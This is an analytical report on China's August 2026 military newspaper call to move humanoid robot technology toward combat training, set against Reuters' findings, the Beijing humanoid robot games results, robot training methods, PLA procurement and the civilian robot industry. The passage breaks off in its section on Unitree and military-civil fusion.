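# The Chinese military newspaper's call to move humanoid robots toward combat roles

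## What PLA Daily said in August 2026 and how much weight it carries

PLA Daily (*Jiefangjun Bao*) is the official newspaper of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). On 28 August 2026 it called on researchers to move advanced technology faster from laboratories to military training grounds for robotic "combatants", in Reuters' English wording.

The occasion for the PLA Daily article was the second World Humanoid Robot Games. According to the city government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing* (2026), the Games ran in Beijing from 22 to 26 August, with 666 teams from 16 countries. Humanoid robots, here meaning machines with a torso, two arms and two legs, boxed, danced and jumped, and some ran 100 meters faster than Usain Bolt. The article came out two days after the Games closed. It reached a wide readership outside China on 7 September, when Eduardo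 Baptista (2026) mentioned it near the top of a long Reuters investigation into Chinese military work on humanoids.

### What the article asked for

Baptista paraphrases the call in a single sentence, quoting only one word, in translation. The sentence doesn't give the article's headline, author, page number or genre. Reuters puts the article two days after the Games ended, and *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026), another notice from the city government, gives 26 August as the last day, which would date the article to 28 August. The Chinese original may well contain arguments, conditions and reservations that the summary leaves out.

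Reuters paraphrases the article as calling on researchers to transfer cutting-edge technologies to the military training ground faster. It mentions no deadline, budget, robot model, number of robots or receiving unit. A newspaper article addressed to researchers binds nobody, unlike a military order, which goes down a chain of command to people who must carry it out. Deployment is further off still, since it means that a unit has the machine and uses it in its regular duties.

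Training grounds are also used to try things out. A week before the robot article, PLA Daily's *野外驻训场变身体系对抗训练“试验田”* (2026) (roughly, "Field training site becomes a test plot for force-on-force training") described an exercise in the Gobi desert. An air force missile unit packed up its equipment under a combat alert and drove to a reserve position tens of kilometers away, while a nearby radar station and an aviation unit playing the enemy also took part. Technology that reaches such a site has left the laboratory, but the troops there may still find that it does not work.

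Reuters' English wording is ambiguous. The training grounds may be places where robotic combatants train, in which case PLA Daily meant robots that already drill with soldiers or soon will. Or the whole transfer may be for the sake of robotic combatants, in which case the newspaper wanted research with a military purpose.

Chinese retellings do not resolve this. Sputnik's *从赛场到战场* (2026) ("From the arena to the battlefield"), a Chinese-language summary by the Russian news agency, follows the second reading and describes the technology as serving the "development" of robot *zhandouyuan* (战斗员). But Sputnik was summarizing Reuters, so its Chinese is translated back from English and is not evidence of what PLA Daily printed. The summary later uses *zhandouyuan* for the people whom soldiers must distinguish from civilians. In that legal sense, a combatant is a person entitled to take a direct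 part in hostilities, so a robot cannot be one. Someone who read only the summary might think that PLA Daily had claimed this legal status for machines. Reuters reported no such claim, and the original term could just as easily be an everyday word for a fighter.

Other outlets made the call stronger as they passed it on:

- In South Korea, Seo (2026), in *어제까지 달리기하던 中 로봇, 전투복 입는다* ("Chinese robots that were running until yesterday put on combat uniforms"), wrote that the newspaper had "strongly" urged the fostering of robot combatants, and added that signs of actual military deployment had appeared.
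- TechSpot (2026) told its readers that China "wants to turn them into" combatants, meaning the robots of the kind seen at the Games. It did keep Reuters' finding that no armed humanoid is known to serve in an operational unit.
- Kruta, in *China Readies Vast Army Of Humanoid Military Robots*, put an army in the headline. Reuters had reported no army, and no number of military robots at all.

In Reuters' version, researchers move technologies, but in two of these three retellings the robot athletes themselves are about to join the military. None of the outlets worked from the Chinese article, and AsiaOne's *From dance floor to war* (2026) is a reprint of the Reuters text, so the number of websites carrying the claim isn't further evidence for it.

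### Which robots, and who steers them

"Robotic combatants" could include more than humanoids. Reuters tied the August article to a humanoid competition, which suggests humanoids, but Baptista describes a 2025 study by Chinese military researchers in which the "combat robots" are humanoids, four-legged robot dogs or unmanned ground vehicles. Armies have used the ground vehicles, which run on wheels or tracks, for much longer than the other two.

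It also leaves open who controls the machine. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance over a communications link. *军用人形机器人走向战场，“终结者”来临？* (2026) ("Military humanoids head for the battlefield: is the 'Terminator' coming?"), an article from the Shanghai news site The Paper, describes two ways to teleoperate a military humanoid. The operator can sit at a console or hold a controller, much as drone pilots do, or can wear a motion-capture system that records their movements for the robot to copy.

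An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, decides and moves without a person steering it during the task. Chinese policy documents usually call the software for this "embodied AI", meaning AI that perceives and acts through a physical body.

The Beijing Games used both autonomy and teleoperation. The athletic contests required full autonomy, as Liu (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua before the opening, in *探营“冰丝带”|人形机器人在运动会前如何备赛训练？* ("How do humanoid robots prepare for the Games?"). In the events for dexterous hands, such as building with blocks or picking up beans with tweezers, most contests called for teleoperation, according to a robot-hand maker's marketing executive quoted in Xinhua's *人形机器人赛场“淬炼” 推动应用场景落地* (2026) ("Humanoid robots tempered in the arena"). A video of a robot doing something impressive with its hands will not usually show whether a person was controlling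 it remotely.

Autonomy in a race is also narrow, since a robot that keeps to its lane without help has shown only that it can do that task in that stadium. The Paper says this carries over badly to war because developers train humanoids on many real and simulated scenes to do a particular job in a particular setting, and no amount of such training will cover everything a battlefield can contain. It concludes that, for now, people steer military humanoids remotely. Wu (2026), in *人形机器人上战场* ("Humanoid robots go to the battlefield"), an October article in China Youth Daily, similarly describes robots with limited autonomy on board that receive commands mostly by radio. A soldier would therefore operate a combat robot built with 2026 technology remotely most of the time.

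### The newspaper and its genres

The PLA is the army of the Communist Party, which commands it through the Central Military Commission. PLA Daily is the Commission's newspaper. Its editors do not publish against the leadership's wishes, so an article urging researchers to work toward robot fighters would not have appeared if the subject were unwelcome. How much more we can infer about the leadership's views depends on what kind of article it was.

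Chinese official newspapers rank their opinion pieces, and experienced readers check a piece's label before reading its argument. An editorial (*shelun*) gives the position of the institution behind the paper. Below it comes the commentary by a "staff commentator" (*benbao pinglunyuan*), which the paper's own writers produce in line with guidance from above. Newspapers also run columns under collective pen names. The opinion menu on the website of People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, lists editorials first, staff commentaries second, and columns such as Zhong Sheng further down. A signed article on technology has lower standing. It gives the view of its author, who may be an expert, and the editors have judged it fit to print, but that does not mean anyone higher up has adopted its proposals.

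Paul Godwin and Alice Miller used rankings of this kind in *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), a study of how Beijing warned adversaries before past conflicts. Their method tracks whether successive warnings come from higher-ranking sources and use harsher wording. A single article about robots can't show that kind of change. The study also deals with threats against foreign governments, and there is no strong reason to think that advice to engineers follows the same rules.

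Baptista does not say where the August article belongs in the ranking, and the report's wording gives only a weak hint. Baptista names the author of a commentary from the previous November, Wang Yonghua, and Wang's employer, but writes "The PLA Daily called for" when describing the August article. The August article may have been unsigned, and so closer to the institution's voice. Baptista may equally have followed the common practice among English-language journalists of crediting a newspaper with whatever it prints.

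The more modest possibility, a signed article or a technology feature, fits what else PLA Daily publishes. It had already run pieces about humanoids in war, including the commentary "What are the combat advantages of humanoid robots?", which OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots are leading the charge into ‘intelligent warfare’* summarizes. It also routinely urges researchers to move faster. In June 2026, PLA Daily's *加速推进科研范式转型* (2026) ("Accelerate the shift in the research paradigm") urged military scientists to replace methods based on preset experience with ones driven by data and AI, and it also used the language of acceleration and a fast-changing battlefield. China Military Online, the PLA's news site, published a piece on a similar theme, *军事科学院国防科技创新研究院瞄准战场需求科研攻关*. Its headline describes an institute of the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main body for military theory and research,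 aiming its work at "battlefield needs".

Against this background, the August call looks ordinary. The PLA's press wants most technologies to move "faster from the laboratory to the training ground", and humanoids were an obvious next subject after five days of televised robot sports. The article is decent evidence that the PLA's press favors military research on such robots, but taken alone it is poor evidence that any commander has decided to field them. If the original turned out to be an editorial or a staff commentary, it would be somewhat stronger evidence of such a decision, because the leadership itself would have chosen to promote the subject.

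### What Reuters found in the records

The rest of the Reuters investigation contains better evidence. Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese documents: military procurement notices, academic studies, patents, official publications, government records and material from defense companies. Baptista concluded from these that China's defense establishment is accelerating research into military uses of humanoids and planning for their eventual deployment in wartime. According to the investigation, interest began to grow in 2024, and the work gained momentum in 2025 and 2026, with a focus on perception, manipulation and training data.

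Much of the material concerns the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the PLA's leading research university. NUDT researchers wrote the "combat robots" study, and the university ran a 2025 competition that it described in part as a proving ground for humanoids to "move toward the battlefield". The Academy of Military Sciences is listed as NUDT's co-host for a 2024 forum that had a session on humanoids. Norinco, a state-owned arms conglomerate, has a humanoid called Fuxi.

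These records differ in what they can prove. A study shows that researchers have considered a use for robots, and sometimes that they have modeled it. The NUDT researchers assumed equipment they expected within five to ten years, so their study is a research plan for machines that did not yet exist. A patent protects an idea whether or not anybody builds it. Company brochures describe what a seller hopes to sell. A procurement notice is stronger evidence because it shows that an institution is prepared to spend money, but it still comes before the purchase. The PLA issued a tender for one humanoid robot in May 2025, and a notice four months later listed an NUDT email address as its contact. Reuters could not determine whether anyone filled either one.

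The documents strongly support the first half of Reuters' conclusion, that research is accelerating, because they are dated, come from several kinds of institution, and become more concrete over time. The second half, "planning for eventual wartime deployment", is easier to misread. It fairly describes researchers working out how robots might clear a building, but Reuters does not describe a general staff plan with units and dates.

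The review also has limits. The published story discusses around a dozen records in any detail, and it does not break down the hundred-odd documents by type or explain how Reuters searched for them. A search for military humanoids finds only documents on that subject, so the total cannot show how prominent humanoids are in PLA research compared with drones, missiles or ships. The only sum Reuters gives for a Chinese project is about $300,000, which is small for any army. The PLA budgeted it in June 2026 for a system to collect and label data for humanoids.

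Baptista reports that Reuters found no evidence that China had placed an armed humanoid with an operational PLA unit, meaning one with regular military duties. The finding does not rule out unarmed humanoids or quadruped robots in such units, or armed humanoids in university laboratories and test centers. Reuters also relied on documents it could obtain, which might contain no trace of a secret program. The finding is still the most important one in the story for judging the August article, because the reporters were looking for signs of military use and had every reason to publish a deployment if they found one.

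China's defense ministry and NUDT did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment on military humanoids. The Academy of Military Sciences did not answer questions about the forum, and Norinco did not reply either. Chinese military institutions often ignore foreign reporters, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

Chinese media reports are consistent with an early stage. At a robot conference in Beijing in August, a manufacturer exhibited Fuxi, a robot that waved a baton and a shield. The Paper called it the first humanoid publicly shown in China that can carry weapons, in this case non-lethal ones mounted on the arm. In late October, Wu judged that every country's military humanoids were still at the beginning and that the US Army was ahead. Wu's article discusses American machines at length and mentions French and Indian efforts, but it names no humanoid in Chinese military service.

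## What the robots did at the Beijing Games

The World Humanoid Robot Games are the closest thing to a public test of the robots PLA Daily may have had in mind. The Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) lists 2,056 robots from 666 teams in 51 events. Thirty events were athletic contests, and 21 were practical jobs in settings such as hotels, factories and emergency scenes. The first Games, in August 2025, had 280 teams and 26 events, six of them practical. Organizers also cut the time limit for the 100 meters from three minutes to one, and for the 1,500 meters from 40 minutes to 15.

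### Speed on the track

The fastest machine was Tiangong Ultra, built by the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics (X-Humanoid). It ran 100 meters in 9.39 seconds on opening night, as Ibrahim and Chan reported in *Humanoid Chinese robots are smashing running records set by humans* (2026). Robots of the same model then ran 8.86 seconds in a semifinal and 8.64 seconds in the final on 26 August, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds. The 2025 robot champion took 21.50 seconds, according to New Scientist's *On your marks, get set, fall!* (2025).

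The 2025 time of 21.50 seconds may be shorter than the time the robot actually took. That year's rulebook, the organizing committee's *2025世界人形机器人运动会比赛规则（第一批）* (2025), set an autonomous robot's ranking time at 0.8 times its measured time. If 21.50 seconds was an adjusted time, the robot took about 27 seconds. The improvement since then is large in either case.

Tiangong Ultra also won the 400 meters for large robots in 38.15 seconds, as Xinhua reported, and the 1,500 meters in 2 minutes 21.64 seconds, according to the city's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude*. It averaged about 10.5 and 10.6 meters per second. Human runners are much slower over 1,500 meters than over 400 because muscles tire in a way electric motors don't. Motors can overheat and batteries can run down, but neither slowed this robot much in under two and a half minutes.

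The sprinting robots were fast partly because their builders left out parts. In Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026), Scott Walter of the robotics investment fund RoboStrategy explained that the builders had removed joints from the arms, hips and ankles and left off the wrists and hands. Lighter limbs take less force to swing. Walter called the sprinters "barely humanoid" and said they couldn't stop without crashing or run a curve. His remark about curves can only apply to the robots set up for the 100 meters, because the same model won longer races on an oval.

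### Were the jumps comparable?

The widely quoted jump of 2.88 meters came from a demonstration at the opening ceremony, as Wang reported in *远超人类，机器人跳高跳出2.8843米* (2026) ("Far beyond humans, a robot jumps 2.8843 meters"). A team from the same Beijing center won the final on 25 August with a higher jump of 3.4 meters, according to CRI's *로봇 제자리 높이뛰기 최고성적 3.4미터 달성* (2026) ("Robot standing high jump reaches a best of 3.4 meters"). Xinhua gives the winning height in 2025 as 95.641 centimeters.

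The 2025 and 2026 contests seem to have measured the same thing. The 2025 rules required robots to take off from both feet without a run-up and land steadily, and judges recorded the height of the lowest part of the robot's body at the top of the jump. A referee at the 2026 Games told Global Times (*China's humanoid robots break records at WHRG*, 2026) that officials attach a tag to the robot's lowest point and measure its rise with an instrument. The 2025 rules also banned springs and other take-off aids. If the organizers kept that ban, the winning height more than tripled in a year.

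The comparison with the human record of 2.45 meters is worse, because that record is for a jump with a run-up. Wang puts the human record from a standing start at around 1.6 meters. A human high jumper also clears the bar one part of the body at a time, whereas the robot's whole body had to be above the recorded height at once. The robot therefore beat the relevant human record by much more than the headlines implied, although in a different event from the one in the headlines.

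### The half marathon

Four months before the Games, more than 100 teams had entered humanoids in a half marathon in Yizhuang, a district of Beijing. Li, Tao and Chen reported in *以竞赛带动创新,从实验走向实战!* (2026) ("Competition drives innovation, from experiment to practice") that Lightning, a robot from the phone maker Honor, won in 50 minutes 26 seconds while navigating autonomously. They give the human record as 57 minutes 20 seconds. Tiangong Ultra had won the first edition in 2025 in 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds, against 19 other teams, according to the Beijing government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025). Only six robots finished that race.

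Li and colleagues report that more than 40 percent of the 2026 teams used autonomous navigation, compared with almost none the year before. Dong and Wu, in *人形机器人跑步前进* (2026) ("Humanoid robots advance at a run"), report that nearly 40 percent of the robots used it. The rules favored autonomy by multiplying remote-controlled entrants' times by 1.2.

The road was harder than a stadium track, with slopes, narrow stretches and several bends of almost 90 degrees. Robots started 30 seconds apart, which reduced crowding. Heat was the main engineering problem. Joint motors get very hot when they run fast for an hour, so many teams piped cooling liquid through the joints. There were fewer falls than in 2025, but some robots still froze or lost an arm.

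| Event | Winner in 2025 | Winner in 2026 | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 meters | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 1,500 meters | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26 s |
| Standing high jump | 0.956 m | 3.4 m | about 1.6 m |
| Half marathon | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s |

### How a humanoid learns to run

Engineers train a controller, called a policy, to move the robot's joints in a sprint, rather than writing out each movement by hand. The policy is usually a neural network. Many times a second, it reads the robot's joint angles, joint speeds and tilt, and sets a target position for every joint. An untrained policy produces random movements, and the robot falls over at once.

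The training therefore takes place in a physics simulation and uses reinforcement learning. The software scores each attempt, adding points for moving at the requested speed and staying upright, and deducting them for falls or wasted energy. It then adjusts the network to make high-scoring movements more likely, and repeats this thousands of times. In *Push the Limit* (2026), a paper on sprinting with a 1.8-meter humanoid, eight graphics processors each simulated 4,096 robots in parallel, nearly 33,000 in all, and a full training run took about 15 hours.

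Robots trained on a score alone can move oddly, so researchers often supply human examples as well. *Push the Limit* used 268 seconds of motion-capture clips of people standing, turning, walking and running, converted to the robot's proportions. Sometimes a team keeps the odd movement. The small robot that won its class in the 400 meters ran with its hands in front of its face and its waist twisting. One of its engineers said in China Central Television's *百米、跳高，这些项目的世界纪录都被机器人打破了* (2026) ("Robots have broken the world records in the 100 meters and high jump") that repeated simulations had shown this gait to be the most efficient.

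No simulation matches a real machine exactly. The real motors may be a little weaker than the model assumes, or the floor more slippery. Engineers deal with this by randomly varying friction, weight, motor strength and sensor delay during training, and by giving the simulated robot an occasional shove. A policy that works across the whole range has a good chance of working on the real robot, because the real robot is then just one more variation.

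The engineers then copy the policy onto the machine. In Wei, Huang and colleagues' *SPRINT* (2026), a real Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, reached 6 meters per second using a policy trained in this general way, without further training. In a second test, *Push the Limit* applied its method to a smaller robot, 1.36 meters tall, which covered 100 meters in 22 seconds. That is within half a second of the winning time at the 2025 Games, and it suggests that the method doesn't depend on one particular body.

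Once the robot is running, it uses sensor readings to correct its movements. Encoders measure the angle of each joint, and an inertial sensor in the body measures rotation and acceleration. If a foot lands late and the torso tips forward, the next readings show the tilt, and the policy moves the next foot to prevent a fall. The robot can do this without seeing the ground, which is good enough on a flat track.

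On stairs or rubble, balance sensors detect a bad step only after the foot has landed, so the robot needs information about the ground ahead. Cameras or a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, scan the surface, and software turns the measurements into an elevation map, a grid that records the height of each small patch of ground. As the robot moves, the software shifts the map to match and fills in patches that the robot's legs hide from view. The policy takes the map as an extra input and can direct the foot toward the middle of a step instead of its edge.

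For the obstacle races, X-Humanoid's engineers used a version with "attention", a learned weighting that gives more influence to the parts of the map that matter most for walking. A company representative told Xinhua that it was meant to keep the robot from bumping into things or stepping into empty space. A map can still be wrong, and one made from cameras or lidar shows a surface's shape but not whether it will give way underfoot.

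### Who was in control

In most events at the 2025 Games, teams could choose between remote control and autonomy, and operators ran beside the track with their robots. One robot in the 1,500 meters collided with another team's operator, according to Huanqiu's *春晚扭秧歌机器人在机器人运动会上夺得1500米冠军* (2025) ("Spring Festival dancing robot wins the 1,500 meters").

The autonomy requirement that Liu reported for 2026 covered the flat races, but the Beijing government exempted the 100-meter and 400-meter obstacle races. Yang, in *机器人“全自主”奔跑！* (2026) ("Robots run 'fully autonomously'!"), reported that scores in the obstacle races would also no longer be adjusted for the type of control, so teams would no longer be penalized for steering their robots.

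Kickboxing, the event that looks most like combat, was another exception. Teams could use wireless remote control, partial autonomy or full autonomy, according to Beijing Daily's *机器人自由搏击高度还原真人规则* (2026) ("Robot kickboxing closely follows the human rules"). For the first time, they could also put a person in a motion-capture suit and have the robot copy the person's punches.

Most of the dexterous-hand contests used teleoperation, and the practical events encouraged autonomy but did not require it, according to an April notice from the Beijing government (2026). Huawei, a technology partner of the Games, said more than 40 percent of events required full autonomy, Reuters reported in SBS's *Faster than Usain Bolt*. If all 30 athletic events had required full autonomy, the share would have been 59 percent.

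A fully autonomous robot could still depend on external equipment. The table tennis rules banned remote control, but the winning team, led by Peking University, told Chinese state television before the contest that its robot had no onboard vision. Ten cameras beside the court tracked the ball. No person chose the robot's strokes, but it could not have played without those cameras. The football tournament for players aged 19 and under had a stricter rule, requiring robots to rely on their own cameras and onboard software once the whistle blew, according to CCTV's *向上攀登、向下扎根！* (2026) ("Climbing up, putting down roots").

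The venue had a purpose-built network in 2026, whereas teams had brought their own in 2025. The carrier China Unicom gave each robot its own network identity and kept the competition network physically separate from media traffic, Liu reported. The company said this would keep the end-to-end delay below 30 milliseconds, during which a robot moving at the pace of the 100-meter final travels about 35 centimeters. China Unicom assigned 335 people to the network and planned to monitor it around the clock. Such a link makes teleoperation much easier than it would be against an opponent who jams radio signals.

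### Falls, fires and collisions

In the 100-meter final, several robots, including the winner, ran into a padded barrier behind the finish line. Some gave off sparks, staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers, and almost all of the robots left on stretchers. They had shown great power in the nine-second race but poor durability. The organizers had put the barrier there because they expected trouble with braking, but it stood only a few meters past the line and left the robots little room to slow down.

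Robots also did badly when they had to work together. Only one team finished the 4 × 100 meter relay on 25 August, and Global Times gives its time as 4 minutes 11.44 seconds. A single robot had covered the same distance in 38.15 seconds. A member of the winning team said the handoff was the hardest part, because two large robots had to meet in a lane 2.1 meters wide without colliding.

Of all the events, the obstacle races most resembled moving over rough ground. The 2025 course already had pebbles, loose bricks, stairs, slopes and a narrow beam, and the organizers added a one-meter-high platform and a field of tires. Chinese state television showed robots climbing the platform and then falling, lying down at the crawling section and tripping over hurdles. A Shandong University robot fell at the platform in the afternoon but got through the 100-meter course that evening, after its team switched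 it to a sideways crawl. The robot had enough strength and balance to clear the platform, but a person had to work out the technique.

### The practical events

The 21 practical events covered nine settings: homes, hotels, industry, emergency rescue, libraries, shops, offices, parks and vehicle charging. Six events took place in real locations such as a school library and hotel rooms, and organizers built full-size replicas in the stadium for the others, according to Chen's *第二届世界人形机器人运动会50个赛项确定* (2026) ("50 events confirmed for the second World Humanoid Robot Games").

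The tasks were long, with several jobs in each. In the shop event, a robot collected the goods listed on a delivery receipt, restocked an empty shelf space, and found two misplaced items and put them back, all without being reset between jobs. The factory event simulated work on an engine assembly line. A robot carried four boxes to racks of different heights, sorted parts that came boxed, bagged, loose and bundled, and fitted valves into holes in a cylinder head. Fitting the valves requires millimeter accuracy and careful control of force, because a valve that is slightly off will jam.

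Results are harder to find for these events than for the races. According to the city's closing notice, "many" robots set out nameplates, printed documents and shredded paper autonomously. The notice doesn't give the number that tried. In the charging event, robots had 30 minutes to plug in three vehicles, charge them and put the connectors back.

Emergency rescue, which included putting out fires, is the setting closest to military work. Li and colleagues describe a separate contest, held the day before the April half marathon, on a 3,500-square-meter course that was modeled on earthquakes, floods and fires and had 17 obstacles. X-Humanoid's Tiangong 3.0 won autonomously after getting past swinging pendulums and breaking through a door. It was the only full-size humanoid in the contest, so the win is better evidence of what this robot could do than of how common the ability is.

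Together with the April events, the Games are strong evidence that the best Chinese humanoids can run fast on prepared ground, keep their balance and recover from small disturbances without a person steering. The evidence that one machine can do a whole job is much weaker, because the sprinters had no hands and people controlled most of the skilled handwork. But a new combined event was a better model of useful work than a sprint, since it required robots to stop for five tasks along a 100-meter track, including delicate handling and carrying heavy objects.

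The stadium events also did not test how robots handle unfamiliar places. Chen reported that organizers would build practice areas for the obstacle races and practical events, and that any registered team could book time there. Teams could therefore tune their robots to the obstacles in advance. The events were also short. A kickboxing match lasted three two-minute rounds, and even the half marathon winner ran for less than an hour. Jonathan Hurst, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told AP that true progress would mean humanoids working autonomously "for hours" in warehouses and factories.

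## How civilian robots reach the military

Chinese military institutions were interested in humanoids about two years before PLA Daily called for their faster transfer to the military. They discussed the robots at a forum in 2024, and in 2025 they ran a contest and tried to buy one. The records Baptista describes suggest a rough order of steps by which a civilian robot might reach a training ground. But the Reuters story doesn't connect the forum to the contest, or either of them to a purchase, and separate offices may have acted without a common plan.

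### From a forum to a tender

The 2024 forum of NUDT and the Academy of Military Sciences covered defense technology in general, with one session on humanoids. That session did not commit anyone to a course of action. The academy's involvement is a little more notable because its work includes military theory, so the subject was no longer only for engineers.

NUDT's contest followed in June 2025. One event simulated "infiltration behind enemy lines", and robots had to enter an area, map it and locate targets. Another simulated their use at military bases to check identities, patrol and carry out discipline inspections.

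The infiltration event is much harder. A robot without a map has to build one while working out its own position on it, usually by matching each new camera image or laser scan to the last. Small errors add up, and after a few corridors the map may show the robot in the wrong room. On a base, the staff can load a map in advance, install chargers and a good radio network, and keep enemies out. Baptista doesn't report which robots entered or how well they performed, so the contest is evidence only of what NUDT wanted robots to do.

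The PLA issued its tender for a single humanoid robot in May 2025, a month before the contest. One robot is enough for a laboratory to take apart and test, but not enough to equip a unit. The PLA also asked for installation and technical training, which suggests it had little experience with such machines.

The September 2025 notice with the NUDT contact address asked for an "embodied humanoid robot intelligent perception and dexterous operation system". NUDT seems to have wanted the parts a humanoid uses to see and handle things. Seeing and handling things were still weak points at the Games a year later.

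The PLA's data system, budgeted at about $300,000 in June 2026, was meant to gather and label recordings from cameras, radar and motion sensors, and to note what terrain humanoids could cross. No contract winner is publicly known for any of the three projects. Tenders can fail, such as when too few companies bid, so even the first robot may never have arrived.

### Why a buyer wants data as well as robots

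A new humanoid can usually walk because its maker has trained it in simulation, where engineers can calculate fairly well what happens when a foot meets hard ground. Seeing and handling objects are harder to simulate, because real places look different in rain, dust or low sun, and the forces between fingers and a loose strap are hard to compute. Developers therefore record robots or people doing these tasks in the real world.

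Baptista doesn't describe how the PLA's system would work, but projects like this usually follow the same steps. A robot, often steered by a person, moves through an area while its sensors make synchronized recordings. Cameras capture what the ground looks like, radar measures distance and speed even in smoke and darkness, and motion sensors record the angles of the joints and the tilt of the body. People or software then label parts of the recordings, as mud or a wall, for example, and engineers train a neural network to predict the labels from the raw readings. When the robot later comes to an unfamiliar slope, the network estimates whether the robot can cross it.

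Software can also use motion data to label some of the camera images. If a robot slips on a patch of ground that its camera recorded two seconds earlier, the software can mark that patch as slippery in the image. With enough examples, the network learns what slippery ground looks like from a distance. The height maps used in the obstacle races lack this information.

Recordings of a person steering a robot can also be used for training. They pair each camera image with the operator's command, and a network can learn from them to give similar commands by itself. Developers call this imitation learning, and many use it to teach robots to handle objects. The June 2026 budget covers terrain, but Baptista's summary doesn't mention handling objects, so the PLA may not have planned for it.

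Data from military settings is not for sale, unlike robot bodies, which anyone can buy. Civilian companies record data in places like electronics factories, among conveyor belts and circuit boards, and have little reason to send their robots through trenches or the hold of a ship. Terrain labels remain useful after the robot that collected them is replaced, but motion data transfers less well to a body with different proportions. The overseas edition of People's Daily noted in a June 2026 article on putting China's robots to work that data from real robots is expensive and slow to collect because it has to come from physical operation.

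The PLA's budget for its data system is small even by civilian standards and would suit a pilot project. An investigation by the research firm Kharon found that Tongji University in Shanghai spent $1.15 million in March 2025 on products from Unitree, China's best-known maker of legged robots. The order included ten humanoids and cost almost four times what the PLA later set aside.

### Fuxi and other products from the arms industry

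Norinco has developed a humanoid product called Fuxi. In company material from August 2026, it described Fuxi as a full-size robot capable of sentry duty, intelligent patrol, all-weather reconnaissance and dangerous jobs. Norinco also said that Fuxi can work with its teleoperation system.

These are all the maker's claims. Reuters cites no test results for Fuxi, such as battery life or control range, and names no buyer. "All-weather" is an especially ambitious claim for a machine with so many moving joints. The teleoperation claim is easier to believe, since other companies already sell such systems. Teleoperation also lets Norinco offer the robot now, without waiting for software that can make every decision, as long as the customer has a working radio link.

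Norinco's four-legged robots are closer to an ordinary arms product. According to *China's robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat* (2026), a China Daily article reprinted by Asia News Network, the company is offering foreign buyers three named models of "robotic wolf", one for strikes, one for surveillance and one for carrying supplies. Fuxi's published description lists guard and patrol work but not attack, although the robot can carry non-lethal weapons.

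Other state arms companies are interested. At a Shanghai AI conference in 2025, a research institute of the defense electronics conglomerate China Electronics Technology Group showed a patrol robot and a machine called Centaur. The Shanghai government's *From firefighting to patrol* (2025) describes Centaur as having two arms above a lower body that combines wheels and legs. Its builders presented it for civilian work, and it isn't a humanoid by this report's definition.

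Civilian software can reach the military the same way. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that could carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometers per hour. It ran on an AI model from DeepSeek, a commercial company, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, which carried an earlier Reuters review of Chinese military records. PLA Daily later called for this sort of commercial-to-military transfer for robots.

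### The commercial industry

The PLA can draw on an industry that makes nearly all of the world's humanoid robots, though published counts of its output differ.

| Source | Period | Humanoids shipped | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BofA Global Research, in Baptista | 2025 | not given | about 95% |
| Xinhua | one year, not named | 14,400 from China | about 80% |
| Industry data in Xinhua | first half of 2026 | about 19,100 worldwide | over 97% |
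| Chinese industry report, in Beijing government | first half of 2026 | over 40,000 from China | 97% |

The last row comes from an industry report released at the World Robot Conference in August and summarized in the Beijing government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026). The other Chinese figures are from Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026), published a day earlier. The two counts for the same six months differ by more than a factor of two. The compilers may have used different definitions, for example by including robots with a human upper body on wheels, but neither article explains its method. China's share is more certain than the totals, since even the lowest estimate is about four of every five humanoids made.

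Most of these robots are no use to an army in their current form, because their makers built them for laboratories, shows, shops and factories. The PLA does gain cheap parts, a large pool of engineers, and suppliers who can deliver replacements quickly.

Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, more than any other company. It also sold more than 18,000 quadrupeds that year, and its revenue was just under 1.7 billion yuan, or about $250 million. On 19 August 2026 it became the first humanoid maker to list on a mainland Chinese stock exchange. Its shares opened at 1,100 yuan, 629 percent above the offer price, and later fell. Unitree planned to spend the proceeds on AI models, new robots and a factory, according to Ma (2026), in *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*.

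### A civilian campaign with deadlines

In June 2026, two months before the PLA Daily article, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the commission that supervises centrally owned state companies started a civilian campaign with a similar aim. They want to move humanoids from demonstrations to routine work, the People's Daily overseas edition reported.

The campaign provides details missing from Reuters' summary of the PLA Daily article. It aims to have humanoids in regular use in a first group of workplaces by the end of 2026. The organizers also want more than 100 valuable applications and the capacity to deploy robots by the ten thousand. They support teams made up of a customer, a robot maker, parts suppliers and a research institute because, as an engineer told the newspaper, robot makers have not understood the workplaces and customers have not understood the technology.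 Recordings of robots training in real workplaces are used to improve the next version, which then goes to more workplaces.

The PLA's own projects include parts of the same cycle on a far smaller scale. Some of the civilian settings also resemble military ones. The campaign covers coal mine inspections, chemical leaks and searches of earthquake rubble. A robot that can climb over a collapsed building for a rescue team could do the same for soldiers, though it would not have operated against anyone trying to stop it.

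The campaign also promotes a 29-character identity code for each humanoid, which stays with the robot from manufacture to disposal. The code might show whether a civilian robot had ended up with the military, but People's Daily does not report who can see the records or whether the PLA's robots will have codes.

### Does Unitree supply the PLA?

Under a policy usually translated as "military-civil fusion", China shares technology, facilities and research between civilian and military users. In a statement quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the US Defense Department says the policy lets the PLA acquire technology from companies, universities and research programs that appear to be civilian. Unitree is the company critics mention most often in connection with the policy, and it has also made a public promise about weapons.

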